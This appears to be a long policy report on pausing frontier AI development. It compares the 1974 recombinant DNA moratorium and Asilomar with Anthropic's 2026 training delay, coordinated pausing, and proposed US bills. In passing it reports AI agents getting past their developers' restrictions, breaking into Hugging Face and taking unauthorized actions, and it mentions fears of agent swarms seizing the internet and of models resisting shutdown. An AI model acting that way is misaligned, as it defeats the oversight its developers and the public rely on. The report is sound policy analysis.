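So far the second interpretation fits the companies' conduct better, although the first fits much of what their leaders say. OpenAI's pauses did not lead to a general halt among its rivals. Despite Anthropic's summer suspensions, METR measured a doubled pace of progress there in October. Anthropic restricted its own tests, but mainly because its own models had misbehaved. No developer stopped frontier training in 2026 because of a rival's accident, and no outside body decided when training could resume. Either would have been a sign that restraint was spreading across the industry.

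The companies say this is partly a problem of competition. OpenAI has said its September pause hurt its competitive position, and it wants common standards so that developers who take longer over safety do not lose out to those who hurry. As of early December there were no such standards.

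## The recombinant DNA moratorium of 1974

In 1974, unlike the AI developers of 2026, molecular biologists in competing laboratories jointly stopped some of their experiments before any accident had happened. They feared that their work with recombinant DNA, which is made by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms, might create a new disease. The moratorium lasted about seven months, and the strict safety rules that replaced it lasted almost four years.

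### From one postponed experiment to a moratorium

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was preparing to join bacterial genes to SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, telephoned him to object that the hybrid might end up in E. coli, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Berg consulted other colleagues and postponed the part of the experiment that used E. coli, according to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991). Donald Fredrickson directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, during most of the controversy that followed.

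Berg's decision bound nobody else, and the work soon became much easier. In 1972 Herbert Boyer's laboratory in San Francisco isolated an enzyme that cuts DNA so that the ends stick to any other DNA cut the same way. Boyer and Stanley Cohen of Stanford used it to join two plasmids, which are small rings of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another. Other scientists then asked for plasmids, and some planned the type of tumour-virus experiment that Berg had given up. Time's *DOOMSDAY* reports that Berg was "really shocked".

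Boyer described the new method at a conference in June 1973, and the participants asked the National Academy of Sciences to set up a committee. Their letter, which Fredrickson quotes, expressed concern but did not call for a moratorium, although the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* dates the call to this conference. The moratorium came from the committee, which Berg led. Berg recalled that at the committee's meeting in April 1974, the geneticist Norton Zinder said that if they "had any guts at all" they would tell people not to do these experiments.

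Eleven scientists signed the resulting letter, which Science published on 26 July. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment:

- **Type 1:** making new plasmids that could give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to produce toxins, that they did not already have.
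- **Type 2:** joining DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself, such as a plasmid.

"Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules" urged caution in joining animal DNA to plasmids or to viruses that infect bacteria, but did not ask scientists to stop these experiments. The rest of molecular biology continued. The letter also asked the NIH to study the hazards and write guidelines, and proposed an international meeting early in 1975. It acknowledged that its concern was based on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

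Many scientists resented the letter. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist, thought it had banned his long-running research, because the version in Nature left out a word. Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama, by contrast, sent hundreds of colleagues a 16-page memorandum in which he pledged to stop his own Type 1 experiments and argued for tighter restrictions. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, recalls that the moratorium was "universally observed" despite the complaints.

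### Asilomar and the graded rules

The promised meeting took place from 24 to 27 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. About 90 participants were American and another 60 came from 12 other countries. Sixteen journalists also attended, on condition that they published nothing until the meeting ended.

James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA and had signed Berg's letter, now wanted the moratorium to end without categorical restrictions. Maxine Singer, one of the organisers, asked him what had changed in six months. Very little had changed, because few experiments had yet measured the hazards. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist based in Britain, proposed crippling the bacteria and plasmids used in experiments so that they could not survive outside the laboratory. Scientists could do this without first settling how large the risk was. One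 group stayed up that night and designed a safer virus for carrying genes.

On the third evening, a panel of lawyers described how courts might hold the scientists liable for accidents, and one suggested that the secretary of labor might have the final say over their rules. Alexander Capron, a panelist, recalls in WBHM's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* that the lawyers warned of less well-informed outsiders stepping in if the scientists did not act. Fredrickson thinks that evening made the participants more determined to reach an agreement.

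They reached one shortly after noon the next day, with only four or five hands raised against it. Watson and Cohen, who had both signed the 1974 letter, were among those opposed. Cohen protested that he could not support a statement without seeing its wording.

In *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) recommended that precautions match the estimated risk and change as knowledge improved. They defined four levels of containment.

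| Estimated risk | Example | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Joining DNA from bacteria that do not normally exchange genes | Restricted access, safety cabinets for work that produces airborne droplets |
| Moderate | Putting DNA from mammals or animal viruses into bacteria | Gloves, negative air pressure, weakened bacteria |
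| High | Making a very virulent human pathogen resistant to more antibiotics | Air locks, showers on leaving, treated exhaust air, bacteria that cannot grow outside the laboratory |

Asilomar replaced the moratorium with a narrower ban and a set of conditions for all other experiments. Scientists were still not to clone DNA from highly dangerous pathogens or DNA containing toxin genes, or to grow more than 10 litres of bacteria that could make harmful products.

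An NIH committee adopted the provisional statement the next day as interim rules for federally funded laboratories. The NIH issued full guidelines on 23 June 1976, and Canada and several western European countries agreed to follow them. A university that broke the rules risked losing its NIH funding. The National Library of Medicine writes that federal agencies compelled the few private laboratories in the field to comply, but *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) describes companies as complying voluntarily.

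Between 1976 and 1979, members of Congress introduced twelve bills to regulate the research, and none became law. Fredrickson preferred guidelines because the NIH could revise them quickly. In January 1979 the NIH relaxed the requirements for work with E. coli, after experiments had caused no harm. Berg estimated that by 2004 scientists had done hundreds of millions of recombinant DNA experiments without any documented hazard to public health.

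### Why the scientists complied

The field was small enough for Berg to choose the Asilomar invitation list himself. Most of the leading laboratories depended on a few public funders, and the NIH funded some European laboratories as well as American ones. But the NIH had no rules to enforce until February 1975. Until then, the moratorium relied on peer pressure and the expectation that funders would soon take an interest.

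The moratorium also required little sacrifice. It covered a small part of the field, and scientists who complied did not expect to fall behind their rivals, who had stopped too. The signatories did not set an end date, but scientists knew that a meeting early in 1975 would consider how to resume the work.

Berg's explanation is that the public trusted the scientists because they had raised the alarm about their own work, despite having every reason to want to be left alone, and that they acted before a permanent opposition could form. He adds that the participants wanted the science to go forward and did not want others to write the rules. The historian Matthew Cobb (2025) argues in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* that they accepted reform because they feared harsher federal regulation. Both accounts suggest that the scientists restrained themselves partly to protect their freedom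 to continue.

### Soviet secrecy, a patent and the absent public

Berg's claim that everyone observed the moratorium can only apply to laboratories that worked in the open. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, in 1972. It was then beginning a massive expansion of its own programme, which became the largest ever undertaken, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. The government wanted to use recombinant DNA to engineer pathogens. Molecular biologists agreed to help in return for much more money for their laboratories, as South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025) explains in its summary of a Nature article.

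Soviet scientists involved in the programme came to Asilomar and hid their role. At the end of the meeting, a spokesman for their delegation told the other attendees that a politically divided world could still have an undivided scientific community.

The organisers had made deception easier by keeping biological weapons off the agenda. *Read an excerpt from Annie Jacobsen's Biological War* (Jacobsen, 2026) quotes Berg as saying in a late interview, "We didn't discuss biological warfare." David Baltimore, another organiser, admitted that they had "somewhat naively" assumed that everyone was keeping to the treaty. The treaty had no provisions for verification, and the scientists' voluntary agreement gave nobody a way to notice the Soviet programme either. Western restraint did not provoke that programme, which had begun expanding before Berg's letter. It is unclear how much gene splicing Soviet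 laboratories managed during the seven months of the moratorium.

Money was already a complication too. Cohen and Boyer applied for a patent on their technique in 1974, the year they signed the letter, as Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* notes. According to Cobb, Berg found out a few weeks before Asilomar and was horrified, because the meeting would have looked like a way of getting rich, but he kept quiet. The patent eventually earned the two universities and the inventors about $255 million. Berg's 2004 essay contrasts Asilomar with later disputes "beset with economic self-interest" but does not mention the patent.

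Critics complained at the time that scientists were deciding a public question among themselves. Science for the People, an activist group that included molecular biologists, sent an open letter to the conference demanding that the moratorium continue until the public had a say. The participants never formally discussed the letter. In an email quoted in Biosafety Now's *spineless again*, the historian Susan Wright argues that the organisers had to exclude military, industrial and medical uses because the meeting was meant to support an earlier decision that the NIH would develop voluntary controls. Berg responded to such criticism by saying that these uses were still far off and that a three-day meeting had to concentrate on the immediate hazards.

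He had a point about the difficulty of a wider agenda. About 300 people from six continents, including activists, artists and social scientists, met at Asilomar for the fiftieth anniversary in 2025. They produced 27 appeals, each of which needed the support of only 10% of participants. Cobb thinks that was a reasonable outcome for such an ambitious meeting, but laboratories could not have used the appeals to decide which experiments to stop.

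### Which conditions hold for frontier AI

The comparison with AI depends on which of the conditions of 1974 still hold.

| Condition in 1974–75 | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| A small field | Partly: few companies can train frontier models, but researchers are numerous and spread across the world |
| Shared funders who could enforce rules | No: companies have many investors and their own customers |
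| A short pause with an expected restart | Yes for the pauses companies have tried, no for a halt of many years |
| Low commercial stakes | No |
| A short list of forbidden experiments | No agreed list |
| Warnings from people doing the work | Yes |
| A technical way to make resumption safer | Only partly |
| A means of detecting secret work | Lacking in 1974, and still undeveloped |

Thorsteinson, who has written about running a university AI safety group, made several of these comparisons in an online comment and concluded that a voluntary AI moratorium would not work. He stresses the size of the AI research community and the far greater incentives, and notes that developers ignored the 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause. The size of the community matters less than he suggests, because most researchers cannot get the computing power for a frontier training run. Fewer organisations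 may have to stop than the number of laboratories that could splice genes in 1974. But these organisations are in at least two rival countries, and no Chinese scientist attended Asilomar.

The objection that AI involves far more money is harder to answer. Anthropic takes in $255 million in about a day and a half, which is as much as the Cohen–Boyer patent earned in its lifetime, without adjusting for inflation. Cobb concludes that once large financial interests are involved, it is too late to do much to restrict a technology. Since he wrote that in 2025, OpenAI has stopped some valuable work for weeks at a time, but no AI company has persuaded its rivals to stop with it, as Berg's committee did.

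AI developers have copied the idea of graded precautions. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, ties its safeguards to how dangerous a model's abilities are. But OpenAI wrote the framework and judges its own compliance. In the 1970s the biochemist Erwin Chargaff objected that the NIH had a conflict of interest because it would be regulating research it funded. The conflict is larger when a company regulates research it hopes to sell.

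It is also less clear how developers would use a pause. The biologists used theirs to plan bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory and stricter containment for riskier experiments, and then relaxed the rules as harmless experiments accumulated. AI has no equivalent of those bacteria, because a stolen or escaped model can run on any suitable computers. OpenAI's agents got past its restrictions again within weeks of the August repairs. A good safety record would also be less reassuring for AI, because each new model is more capable than the last, while E. coli did not become more capable between 1975 and 1979. If the length of tasks that AI can complete keeps doubling every four months, it will more than triple in seven months, which is how long the moratorium lasted.

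The case for restraint is stronger now in one respect, because AI developers have the break-ins of 2026 as evidence, whereas Berg and his colleagues stopped without any accident to point to. This counts against the idea that AI companies are only waiting for better evidence of danger. The biologists acted on much weaker evidence because they lost little by stopping and could be fairly sure that their competitors would stop too.

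## Anthropic's training delay of November 2026

In November 2026, Anthropic postponed pretraining for its next frontier model. It had no assurance that its competitors would stop too, whereas biologists could expect competing laboratories to stop when Berg's committee asked them to. People had been asking AI developers to slow down for more than three years, and Anthropic had already made and withdrawn one promise to pause.

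### Earlier calls for a pause

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking all AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Thousands of people signed it, including Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. No leading developer paused, and Musk launched his own AI company, xAI, less than four months later.

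Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers would have had nothing useful to do with the time. That year's models could not act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The argument is weaker against the letter's other aim, giving governments time to prepare regulation, because they could have done that whatever the models were like.

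Later in 2023, Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. It dropped that commitment in February 2026. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). In June, Anthropic argued that the industry needed a pause but that it could not pause alone, because less cautious developers would continue. Many readers took this as lip service, according to the online post *what if anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities*.

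The next appeal came in July, when 1,224 employees of frontier developers signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter which thezvi reproduces in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They warned that automated AI research might outpace people's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing frontier development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet, so people could sign without agreeing that it was time to do so. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter.

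Amodei went further in September, when he wrote that developers must improve their models more slowly. AI had begun to speed up AI research, and the attack on Hugging Face had alarmed him. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents more capable than the one in that attack, and no better aligned, could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers). His plan had three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments.

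Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, and the steps that would slow development all depended on others. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) objects that this commitment lets other people check what Anthropic does without slowing anything down.

### What Anthropic held back

Anthropic delayed training on its own, and Amodei described the delay in his second essay on 30 November. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic had already told investors, in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, that it had put off pretraining for more than a month to protect the new model's weights from theft. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run it. Amodei says that no security incident, or credible fear of one, prompted the decision.

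| What Anthropic held back | For how long | What continued |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of its next frontier model | From November until at least January | Smaller-scale research and development |
| Use of each new frontier model in research to make future models more capable | 14 days after training | Safety, security and alignment work |
| General release of new frontier models | Until it can detect and prevent misuse better | Sales of models already released |

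Anthropic also delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model, according to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*.

Anthropic had already moved dozens of people from its pretraining, RL and inference teams to security, alignment and monitoring, and was moving well over 100 in total. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that Anthropic also set up restricted computing environments for its most sensitive weights, reviewed its training data and began replacing outside software with its own. Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, a number that is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were.

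Anthropic had similarly moved staff during the summer, when around 150 product engineers went to security, reliability and privacy work. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), each of those teams had to meet set security criteria before it could return. The condition for ending the November delay is looser because Anthropic decides what counts as satisfactory progress on safety and security. It will extend the delay if it has not made that progress by January.

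Six weeks is also an upper estimate of the research time Anthropic would lose if it resumed in January. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Amodei acknowledges in a note to the essay that the smaller-scale research will make up for part of the delay, but by no means all of it. The hold on releases was also recent, since Anthropic had released new versions of its top models, Fable and Mythos, on 9 November.

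The 14-day wait currently slows research even less, because researchers can keep using the previous model in the meantime. Suppose a new model lets them work 20% faster. In 14 days with the old model, they do what would have taken 11.7 days with the new one, so they lose about 2.3 days. If the new model doubled their speed, they would lose seven days. The loss grows as each model contributes more to developing the next, which is the process Amodei wants to restrain, but it can never exceed 14 days per model. He wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

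### OpenAI's essay and Google's releases

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published an essay for the company, *People must remain in control of the future*. They propose limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence may become. They argue that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. The limits could rise as safety techniques improve and people become more capable.

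Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. At the first threshold, the main test would be whether people can still monitor what the model is doing. Altman and Brockman write that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control of its future, and that every frontier developer should be willing to make the same commitment.

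Altman called this a high-level idea whose details will matter a lot, in a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that the two men do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that developers comply, or what would happen if one did not.

OpenAI wants to base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Because GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, a limit based on perplexity alone would have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress between the two. OpenAI would also use other evaluations, but the thresholds would then have to depend mostly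 on those.

Altman and Brockman did not announce another pause. OpenAI was selling its new GPT-6.2. Google had released four frontier models in its Gemini 4 series since mid-October, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The latest, Gemini 4 Neon, came out on 18 November, and Google says it ranks first on an index of coding agents.

### How much time one company can buy

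Suppose the leading developer would reach a new level of capability at time T, and the next developer at T + d. If the leader delays by t, it gets there at T + t instead. The frontier advances when the first of them gets there, so the delay holds the frontier back by the smaller of t and d.

Amodei writes that American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The table assumes the leader is two months ahead of its closest American rival.

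| Who delays | Length of delay (t) | Lead over the next developer (d) | Frontier slips by |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leader alone | 6 weeks | 2 months | 6 weeks |
| The leader alone | 6 months | 2 months | 2 months |
| All leading American developers | 6 months | 6–12 months | 6 months |
| All leading American developers | 2 years | 6–12 months | 6–12 months |

In the first case, the whole delay gives the world extra time, and the leader stays a little under three weeks ahead. In the second, the rival takes the lead after two months. The remaining four months give the world no extra time and leave the former leader four months behind. A company acting alone can therefore give the world no more extra time than the length of its lead, which is some justification for the condition that Anthropic put into its policy in February.

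The first row also depends on Anthropic having been ahead. If Google or OpenAI was already ahead, Anthropic's delay did not hold back the frontier. Outsiders cannot easily tell which company was ahead, because public rankings leave out unreleased models.

This falls far short of what Amodei hopes for. He thinks that an extra year or two of alignment research before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. If Chinese developers are 6 to 12 months behind and keep their pace, even a pause by every American company could gain at most a year, and only if the lead were at the top of his range. He would need China to slow down as well, or a larger lead, which helps explain why he also supports strict controls on chip exports.

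The assumption that rivals keep their pace could be wrong in either direction. They might speed up if customers, investors and researchers left the company that paused, or slow down if they had been relying on its work. Followers can train on a leader's outputs and use methods it has already shown to work. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are 6 or 7 months behind and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow so closely. If that is right, they would slow down as they caught up with a leader that had stopped, and a pause would gain more time than the formula gives.

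Holding back a finished model can keep followers from copying it, which may help the leader stay ahead. ChinaTalk does not count this as pacing, because capabilities inside the company grow as fast as before.

### Coordinated pausing

A group of developers can buy more time than one, because d becomes the distance to the nearest developer outside the group. Alaga and Schuett proposed a way to organise this in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), which has five steps:

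1. Developers, or outside evaluators, test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails a set of tests, its developer pauses certain research and development.
3. The other developers learn of the result and pause related work of their own.
4. Researchers analyse the dangerous capability and put safety precautions in place.
5. Developers resume once they meet agreed safety thresholds.

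Alaga and Schuett describe four ways developers could pause. Developers could do so voluntarily under public pressure, or agree in advance to pause under certain conditions. They could also have one auditor test all their models and agree to stop if any model fails. Finally, the law could require both the tests and the pause.

The main legal obstacle is antitrust law, which forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict competition. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to delay their next models, customers would have fewer products to choose from, and a court might treat the agreement like any other deal to limit supply. Good intentions are not a reliable defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had banned competitive bidding among its members, although the society argued that price competition would endanger public safety.

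The voluntary version carries the least legal risk because each company decides for itself, but no company can be sure that the others will stop. The second and third versions offer more assurance, but they depend on the kind of agreement that might be illegal. A legal requirement avoids this problem because the companies do not have to agree on anything.

Amodei therefore wants the government to exempt such coordination from antitrust law. Altman said in September that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or for legislation to start reassuring the public, according to Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*. His example was the "safety cases" that OpenAI writes before major RL runs to explain why it believes they are safe. The two positions are compatible, because a company can write safety cases or admit auditors by itself but needs other companies to agree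 on a common pace.

In 2026 the industry had parts of the first two steps in place and almost nothing of the third. OpenAI stopped work after its own agents misbehaved, but no rule required Anthropic or Google to stop related work. Altman and Brockman complain that OpenAI increasingly makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. METR has examined both OpenAI and Anthropic from the inside, which makes the single-auditor version easier to imagine. Neither company has promised to stop if METR finds something alarming at the other.

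### Restraint as an example

Without an agreement, Anthropic can still hope that other companies will copy it. Amodei calls this a "race to the top". He asks recruits who joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies usually become much more interested in the practice after hearing this a few times. Customers and journalists can create similar pressure. A practice that several companies already follow is also easier for a government to require, since nobody can claim it is impossible.

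The embedded evaluators are the best recent evidence for this. Anthropic committed to them in September without waiting for anyone else, OpenAI promised to do the same, and the White House accord later that month recommended similar steps to the whole industry. According to thezvi, the companies have since given the evaluators less than the employee-like access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

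Copying a training delay is much more expensive than giving an evaluator a desk. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) points out that every week a company holds back gives its rivals a chance to win customers, investors and researchers with a better model. Companies can also copy a rival's weaker safeguards. Since 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has allowed it to relax its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

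OpenAI's essay of 30 November is weak evidence that Anthropic's example worked. It came out only hours after Amodei's, and Pachocki had presented the perplexity idea eight days earlier, so its main proposals were probably not a response to the delay. A matching delay by OpenAI or Google would be far stronger evidence.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi, has a more basic objection: Anthropic tries to stay in the lead so that it can have the most influence over safety practices, but this pushes everyone else to develop superintelligence faster. He thinks the practices it wants others to copy are still woefully inadequate, so the influence doesn't justify the acceleration. He also finds no explanation of why Amodei believes Anthropic can build such systems safely, or why the company would notice in time if it could not. He wants Amodei to say plainly whether he would support an indefinite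 pause if every relevant country and company took part.

Amodei concedes part of this, writing that being ahead speeds up the field and that a company can still set an example from second place, though less powerfully. He argues in Anthropic's defence that it has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead. It held back Mythos from February to June, and it refuses to sell to companies based in China. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (thezvi), Mowshowitz accepts that such decisions were sacrifices, but he also discusses counterexamples listed by the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin, including Anthropic's huge purchases of compute and its abandoned promise to pause.

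Those costs are good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes sacrifice money for safety. They do not show whether its methods would work on a superintelligence, which is what Mowshowitz asked. Neither does the delay, because fixing security flaws makes a model harder to steal without making its goals easier to understand.

### The charge of self-interest

Other critics doubt Anthropic's motives. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see pretraining begin. The October prospectus described the delay as a risk to investors, while the November essay, published after the shares had begun trading, described it as an act of leadership. Anthropic also kept releasing models, with Claude Opus 5.5 coming out ten days after Amodei's first essay and the new Fable and Mythos models ten days before the shares were listed. Tech Trenches admits that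 it cannot prove anyone planned the timing.

It does believe that Anthropic moved the date, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The prospectus also helps Anthropic's case by showing that the company chose the delay at least five weeks before publicising it, and warned investors that safety measures could reduce its revenue and slow its progress relative to competitors. Anthropic could settle much of the doubt by letting its embedded evaluators confirm publicly when pretraining was due to start and when it did.

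The broader accusation is regulatory capture, in which leading companies shape the rules to keep out competitors. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that incumbents with large legal teams would write the rules for frontier developers, and that Amodei worries about aligning AI but not about the officials who would have power over it. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, had already accused Anthropic in 2025 of regulatory capture through fear-mongering.

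The economist Alex Tabarrok replies that real regulatory capture happens slowly and mostly behind closed doors, whereas people are debating AI rules in the open and much of the public distrusts the industry. His account of an open debate fits Amodei's essays, but it fits less well with the draft bill that Anthropic was promoting to Congress in October, which the public saw only because somebody leaked it.

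Anthropic could be sincere about the danger and still profit from the rules it recommends, so its motives do not show whether the delay was worthwhile. But a rival that regards the delay as marketing has little reason to match it. January will be a better test of Anthropic's commitment than November was, because if the security work is unfinished by then and Google has pulled ahead, another delay would hurt the company much more than the first six weeks did.

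## Speed limits and bans proposed in United States law

Congress could bind every American developer at once, which no company can do by setting an example. It could also spare companies the antitrust risk of agreeing on a pace among themselves. By December 2026, Congress had passed no law limiting frontier training. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI in the meantime. Amodei wants rules that would slow development without stopping it.

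### From a pause to a prohibition

*Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, quotes the March 2023 open letter's call for governments to "step in and institute a moratorium" if developers would not pause.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the letter, published the Statement on Superintelligence. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that this could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Unlike the 2023 pause, which would have stopped the next generation of models and then expired, the prohibition would not restrict weaker AI and would last until developers had persuaded scientists and the public.

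Sanders announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI began releasing Astra. He was the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). His bill combines a temporary pause like the one in the 2023 letter with a ban stricter than the Statement's. Congress would have to pass another law to end the ban, as Landes points out in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, and scientific consensus would not be enough.

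### The Sanders–Casar bill

The definition changed within three weeks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of 3 September, covered any AI that could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. That might have outlawed Astra, which was already on sale, since OpenAI's president said the same day that it could qualify as artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI about as capable as people across most tasks.

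The version introduced on 23 September counts an AI as superintelligent if it exceeds human performance "across most domains" or could destroy or disempower humanity, according to the press release reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Even this definition is broader than the usual meaning of superintelligence. It is unclear from the release whether the comparison is with an average person or the best expert, so an AI slightly better than most people at most tasks might qualify.

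The bill would ban anyone from developing, deploying, acquiring or distributing such a system. It would also restrict weaker systems with dangerous capabilities, such as resisting shutdown or carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks. A new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence would license developers, inspect advanced models and approve them before release. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, the department could order a company to disconnect a system from the internet, modify it or disable it. Because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the department might well start with existing models.

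People who recklessly break certain provisions of Sen. Sanders's bill could go to prison for up to 20 years, and others could face a 10-year ban from the industry. Companies could lose their intellectual property or face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains as forced dissolution. An earlier Senate bill, Josh Hawley's S. 2938, would fine developers at least $1 million a day for deploying advanced AI without taking part in a federal evaluation programme. Anthropic takes in about $184 million a day, so the minimum fine would be about 0.5% of its daily revenue.

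The pause would have the most immediate effect. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the House bill covers systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. Nobody could train, modify or fine-tune these systems, or deploy unreleased ones, until the department was fully staffed and had issued its safety rules. Models already released could stay on the market. Taken literally, though, the ban on modification would also stop a developer from retraining a released model to correct dangerous behaviour.

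By outside estimates, GPT-4 passed 10²⁵ operations in 2023, so the pause would cover every current frontier model and many weaker ones. But a fixed threshold becomes less effective as algorithms improve. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, after three years a training run of 10²⁵ operations would achieve what takes 27 times as many today. To keep the same limit on capability, the head of the department would have to lower the threshold to about 3.7 × 10²³ operations by then. The bill provides for annual adjustments, but only a determined official would keep extending the law to smaller developers.

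The length of the pause would also depend on who was in office. A president who disliked the law could end the pause early by staffing the department quickly and issuing weak rules. Officials who neglected the department would prolong the pause by delaying appointments.

### Amodei's five principles

Amodei's November essay outlines a law but is not a draft bill. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, summarises what its five principles would require:

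1. **Risk assessment:** developers assess the risks before they train an advanced model or use it internally.
2. **Testing and auditing:** independent experts test models, and the government can block those it considers unsafe.
3. **Embedded evaluators:** every company admits them, with access like an employee's.
4. **A speed limit:** developers wait, possibly for 60 to 90 days, before using a powerful new model to build a more advanced one.
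5. **Pacing:** developers must meet safety thresholds before they advance their models further.

Anthropic had long supported risk assessments for models that companies sell. Extending them to training and internal use matters because a model can speed up AI research long before customers can use it.

The speed limit restricts how often AI can improve its successor. Even if training took no time, a wait of 60 to 90 days per model would allow only four to six generations a year, each helping to build the next. That would prevent the most extreme scenarios, in which many generations follow one another within weeks, but it would still allow much faster progress than today's. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, told TechCrunch that nothing in the proposal would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating".

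The pacing principle could be much stronger or much weaker than the speed limit, depending on its thresholds. If no developer could meet a particular threshold, the law would halt American frontier development until one could. Amodei supports the principle but calls a halt undesirable, so he probably expects companies to meet the thresholds.

Amodei wants any federal law to be a minimum standard that states can exceed in most areas, according to Lotz. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, likes much of the essay but doubts that Anthropic will support such a law. The one federal bill its lobbyists have promoted, the October draft, would override certain state AI laws and let the government block a dangerous model only when it posed imminent catastrophic harm. As a test, Bullock proposes that somebody write the strong bill Amodei describes and ask Anthropic to support or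 oppose it in public.

### The AI Futures Project's scheme

In the summer of 2026, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, offered more specific rules in *How to pace the US frontier*. The paper sets out four options, roughly from the easiest to the hardest to run, and recommends choosing only one of the middle two.

| Rule | What auditors check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
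| A temporary pause, with all compute serving customers | That no compute goes to training or research | Companies could generate training data in advance |
| At least 70% of compute for customers and 25% for published safety research | How each company divides its compute | Most of the delay comes early, when it is worth least |
| Only models at least nine months old may help with AI research | Which models researchers use, and for what | Auditors must decide what counts as AI research |
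| A cap on each company's risk, such as 1% a month | Forecasts of catastrophe by several outside groups | The forecasts are subjective |

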